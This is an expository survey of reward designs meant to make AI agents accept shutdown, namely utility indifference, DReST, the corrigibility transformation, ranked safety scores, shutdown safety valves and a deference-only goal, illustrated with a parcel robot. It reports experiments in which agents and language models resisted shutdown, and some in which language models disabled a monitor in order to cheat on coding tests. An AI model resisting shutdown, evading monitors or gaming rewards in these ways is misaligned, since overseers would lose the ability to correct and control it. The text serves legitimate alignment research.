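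The design in *Corrigibility Transformation* is less sensitive to the critic's errors, because the agent receives its predicted reward whether or not it accepts shutdown. In a test on a small grid, the bonus for accepting was 8 points. An estimate that is 20 points too high raises the value of both options by 20, so accepting is still worth 8 more. In the experiments, this agent generally accepted shutdown, while agents with the other training set-ups did so less than 10% of the time. However, the design sets γ to zero, so the agent considers only its immediate reward. A brain-like AGI would plan further ahead and could seek out shutdown signals to collect the 8 points.

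## Other reward rules for shutdown that the module could run

Instead of the shutdown correction, a reward module could run one of several newer proposed rules, such as the one in *Corrigibility Transformation*. These rules differ in what the module must compute, which defect of utility indifference they remove, and what drawbacks they have.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to tampering

Elliott Thornley's theorem helps explain why the correction has to be so exact. Its premises look harmless, except for the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering as such. The agent's preferences aren't circular and don't depend on what other options are available, and it always prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It is indifferent to moving probability between outcomes it likes equally, and it plans by predicting its own later choices. As Thorstad restates the theorem, the agent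 reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects with one, and reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects without one.

According to the theorem, the agent has no reason to tamper with the button if it has no preference between a press and no press. Utility indifference removes the preference with an exact tie, such as 100 points with a press and 100 without. One more parcel in either case breaks the tie. Thornley instead proposes a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to either option. For example, someone torn between careers in music and medicine may still have no preference if doctors' salaries rise slightly.

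Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, apply this idea to how long an agent runs. They want the agent to have preferences between trajectories (complete runs) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The parcel robot would prefer a full day with more parcels to a full day with fewer. It would have no preference between a run that ends at noon with 50 parcels and one that ends in the evening with 100, even if the evening total rose to 1,000. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent that prefers an option always chooses it, and an agent with no preference chooses at random.

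Thornley and colleagues argue that this would not lead a robot to jam its receiver every other day, because a deployed agent rarely gets to pick a length directly. Its actions only change the odds of each length. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one has no reason to give anything up for better odds of either, just as someone who settles a question by tossing a coin has no reason to pay to have the coin weighted. If resisting shutdown always means giving something up, the agent will not resist. They consider this argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

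### A reward that falls with repetition

To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues have it play the same small game many times in a row, and they pay it less for a length it has already chosen often. They call the rule Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). For picking up a coin, the agent receives

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The run's position in the series is i, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and the main experiments used 0.9.

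Suppose a run can have one of two lengths and the agent collects everything it can each time. The first run brings a reward of 1. A second run brings about 0.95 if it has the same length and about 1.05 if it has the other. An agent that always chooses the same length gets 1.95 for two runs, while one that tosses a coin gets 2.00 on average. Alternating would bring 2.05, but the agent can't alternate because it can't tell which run it is on. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

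In their main test, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 runs. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same run length, to 1, for one that chooses both equally often. The ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and nearly always pressed the delay button, while the DReST agents averaged 0.99. The DReST agents collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

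*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and two language models. DReST agents trained with two common algorithms scored 11% and 18% higher than ordinary agents on the same measure of usefulness. The researchers also put the language models in situations unlike their training, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The average probability that they did so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. That is a large improvement, but a robot that interferes with its shutdown in a quarter of cases would still be dangerous.

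A reward module could easily time each run and count how often each length has occurred. It would have to get m from the critic, but a rough value would do. When Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and made one coin up to ten times as valuable as the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means the agent still chose the less favoured length at least 11% of the time. The shutdown correction tolerates much less error, since an estimate only 20% too high gives the robot a reason to seek presses.

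Memory is a bigger obstacle. A brain-like robot would remember that yesterday was a long day, and it could earn more reward by alternating long and short days. Each morning it would prefer a day of a particular length and might give something up to get it. Designers would have to erase its memory between training runs, which would be hard to combine with learning on the job. The module would also have to hold back the reward until the end of the run, because it wouldn't know the length until then.

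In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson objects that Thornley's agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The agent compares its options separately for every possible run length, however unlikely. Suppose pressing the button at noon fails to stop the robot in one case in a million. Reaching for another parcel makes no difference if the run ends at noon and is better if the run continues until evening, so the robot carries on working. A utility-indifferent agent similarly plans for a future without a press.

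The drawback Thorstad describes, that the agent passes up coins in longer runs, has a similar origin. He compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he is jailed. The tax dodger ignores how not paying affects his chance of being jailed, and the agent ignores how its actions affect the length of the run. This is a mistake for the tax dodger, but it keeps the agent from trying to get a longer run.

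### Rewarding the robot as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation lets designers keep ordinary preferences and change the reward for each action. It has five steps:

1. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent cares only about its next reward, and make that reward the long-run value of the action under the original goal. The agent no longer needs to protect its future goal, but an action like jamming the receiver may still have a high value.
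2. Give the agent a free way to refuse a shutdown request. Each action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any request that arrives and one that accepts it. Jamming the receiver becomes a waste of effort.
3. Give both versions the reward that belongs to refusing.
4. Add a small bonus for the version that accepts.
5. Issue the reward when the agent selects the action, before it carries the action out.

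The table applies this to the parcel robot, with a 40% chance of a press at noon and a bonus of 1 point.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse a press | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the button alone, accept a press | 80 | 101 |
| Jam the receiver, refuse a press | 95 | 95 |
| Jam the receiver, accept a press | 95 | 96 |

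The robot leaves the button alone and accepts a press, although this was originally its worst option. Hudson proves that an optimal agent of this kind performs as well as the original until someone requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, and that other people and systems don't react to the agent's goal. Because the reward arrives before the action takes effect, an agent that came to care about reward itself would gain nothing by tampering with the code.

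Issuing a reward at selection fits Byrnes's model, in which the module scores a thought before the robot acts on it. The first step, switching off the robot's foresight, doesn't fit because the module can't do it. A robot that added up these rewards over many steps would count the afternoon's parcels again at each step, which would give it a strong reason to stay switched on.

The robot must also be able to refuse a request without losing reward, at least in training, so that the critic can learn what happens when it refuses. Hudson suggests that accepting a request could lead to shutdown only some of the time during training. If the button were wired straight to the motors, the robot could not refuse, and the critic would have to estimate the value of refusing without having observed it. Blocking the button must also reduce the robot's reward, since the transformation does not discourage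 ways of preventing a press that lose no reward.

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent crossed a grid with a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two versions with an active tile, which is almost every request. In a second grid, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered a request to replace the agent's policy. When fruit was scarce, transformed agents accepted 95% of the time. Agents with a large fixed reward for being updated accepted 74% of the time, and they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger an update. These agents resemble the robot that tries to get itself stopped on a slow day.

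Hudson also asked three language models to cheat on coding tests while a monitor read their reasoning. Given the chance to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt based on the transformation reduced this to 1%, but it also told the models not to disable the monitor, so the result may mostly show that they follow instructions.

An extension lets the robot also refuse updates on behalf of agents it builds, so it loses no reward by making them obedient. If it builds one that isn't corrigible, it receives a penalty larger than any possible gain from doing so. This would deal with the helper cart that lacks a stop function, but the designers must list the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work and suggests, as a first approximation, counting the training of a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The module would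 still have difficulty detecting an agent that nobody has registered.

### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi gives the robot a direct reason to look after its button. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward function meets all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down or rewire its own reward, and some disasters earn it a small positive reward. His alternative adds up five separate scores, with weights that put safety first:

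1. deference, which is +1 if the agent waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off;
2. access to the off switch, which falls if the agent changes the chance that the switch works;
3. truthfulness, which is −1 if any of the agent's messages is false;
4. low impact, which falls if the agent changes what it would be possible to achieve afterwards;
5. the ordinary task.

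Suppose the task can bring between −100 and 100 points and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1. Weights of 3,400, 2,300, 2,200, 2,100 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval loses the robot 6,800 points, far more than it could gain from parcels. In the single-round version, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the shutdown button working, tells the truth and avoids side effects. Unlike utility indifference, these rewards would give the robot a reason not to disable its button or mislead the supervisor. However, the supervisor would have to approve every action, and a truthful robot could still leave out what she needs to know.

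Nayebi also bounds the chance of a safety failure when learning is imperfect. In one round, it is at most a constant times the total error, where errors in the scores count four times. With the weights above, the constant is about 0.11. If the scores are exact and the planner falls 1 point short of the best total, the chance of failure is at most about 11%. But if a learned predictor misjudges access to the switch by 0.01, the weight of 2,300 makes that a 23-point error, and the bound exceeds 100%. Larger weights help only up to a point, because they also magnify the predictor's errors.

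The theorem for agents that act many times has a condition that rules out most planners. Each safety margin has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the highest total score the agent can get in one round. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the highest total is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. The agent would then weight reward one step ahead less than a ninth as much as immediate reward, so the theorem wouldn't cover a robot that plans a day's work.

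Byrnes's scorecard already gives the module separate numbers, so the structure would fit. The module could detect an approval signal sent over a wire, but it couldn't check whether the robot's messages were true. It would need learned predictors for truth, impact and probably access to the switch. The robot could look for plans that exploit errors in those predictors.

### Making shutdown the goal

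In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) drops the requirement that the agent should not seek shutdown. Building on work by Simon Goldstein, Pamela Robinson and others, he makes shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. A system too weak to reach the off switch does useful work, while one powerful enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and turns itself off.

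The AI runs inside two sandboxes, which are software barriers that limit what it can affect, and the off switch lies between them. Designers make the outer barrier as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough for any worrying ability to break it. For example, they could tell the AI about a web page that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits. If the AI gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages, the quickest way to its goal would be to use that ability at once to trigger the shutdown.

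This would help because the module can't detect whether a robot is able to copy itself to another computer. A robot with that ability could also visit the page, and would have an incentive to. The module would only need to give a large reward for shutdown and ordinary rewards for work, without estimating the future reward lost by shutting down.

However, designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability. Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI, based on four assumptions: some lower level of ability is enough to break the inner barrier, developers test a system at that level before building stronger ones, that system immediately presses the switch, and the developers then stop. He offers the proof mainly to show how much has to go right. Developers might instead strengthen the inner barrier after each shutdown to get their work done. People might also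 come to depend on the AI before it finds a way to switch itself off.

Thornley and colleagues raise two further objections to shutdown-seeking agents. Such agents might misbehave on purpose so that humans shut them down, and they might do serious harm to make sure that nobody can turn them back on. Conitzer's weak inner barrier gives a dangerous system an easier way to shut down than misbehaving, but a robot that can't reach the switch could still drop parcels until the supervisor presses it. Conitzer also considers whether the AI should want to press the button or to be off, and suggests that it should want to press the button and thereby shut down. A reward module couldn't reliably distinguish the press from the shutdown, since both happen at the same moment. A robot that came to want button presses might prefer to be restarted so that the button could be pressed again.

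### Human control as the only goal

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed training an AI whose only goal is to defer to its human operators. Some designs add safety to a task, but this AI would have no other task, no moral values, and no view about how the world should be. Harms argues that any other goal, even a good one like curing cancer, gives an AI reasons to resist correction.

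Harms's idea of corrigibility includes working carefully, with little impact, and reporting problems before anyone asks. A robot with this goal would repair its receiver and tell the supervisor about the parcels in front of the fire exit, whereas utility indifference gives a robot no reason to do either. The robot with Harms's goal would shelve parcels only because somebody told it to. It would also obey a malicious operator as readily as a good one. Harms calls the plan "extremely dangerous".

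The module would have to reward deference, for example when the robot shut itself down willingly or gave up power. It could detect the shutdown but not whether the robot was willing, and most of what Harms means by human control exists only as learned concepts. Byrnes lists curiosity among the things general intelligence needs, so the module would probably also have to reward curiosity early in training. If the robot came to want knowledge for its own sake, deference would no longer be its only goal. Harms says essentially no experiments have followed from his proposal, so nobody knows how well training would produce a robot whose only goal is deference.

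### Optimal agents, trained policies and written goals

The proposals offer different kinds of assurance, so a theorem for one and an experiment for another are hard to compare directly.

| Proposal | What the module would compute | What the assurance concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The value of the lost future | An optimal agent with a known utility function |
| DReST | The length of each run and how often it has occurred | An optimal policy, and trained policies in small tests |
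| Corrigibility transformation | The value of each action if the robot refused to stop | An optimal short-sighted agent, and trained policies in two grids |
| Ranked safety scores | Five separate scores | An optimal or nearly optimal agent for a written goal |
| Safety valve | A large reward for shutdown | An informal argument about an agent that pursues its written goal |
| Human control as the only goal | A reward for deference | A goal that training might produce, without a proof or a test |

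A theorem about optimal agents describes what would earn the highest score, but a brain-like robot may want something else. Nayebi's limit on failures allows for errors in the scores and the planner, but it assumes the agent is still trying to maximise roughly the written total, so it would not apply to a robot that ended up wanting parcels instead.

Tests of trained policies avoid that assumption because they measure what the agent does. But they cover only the situations tested, and the agents in the grids had no detailed world model or plans to protect. The language models that Cullen and colleagues tested outside their training situations are closer to the case that matters, and the training reduced their interference with shutdown by only about half.
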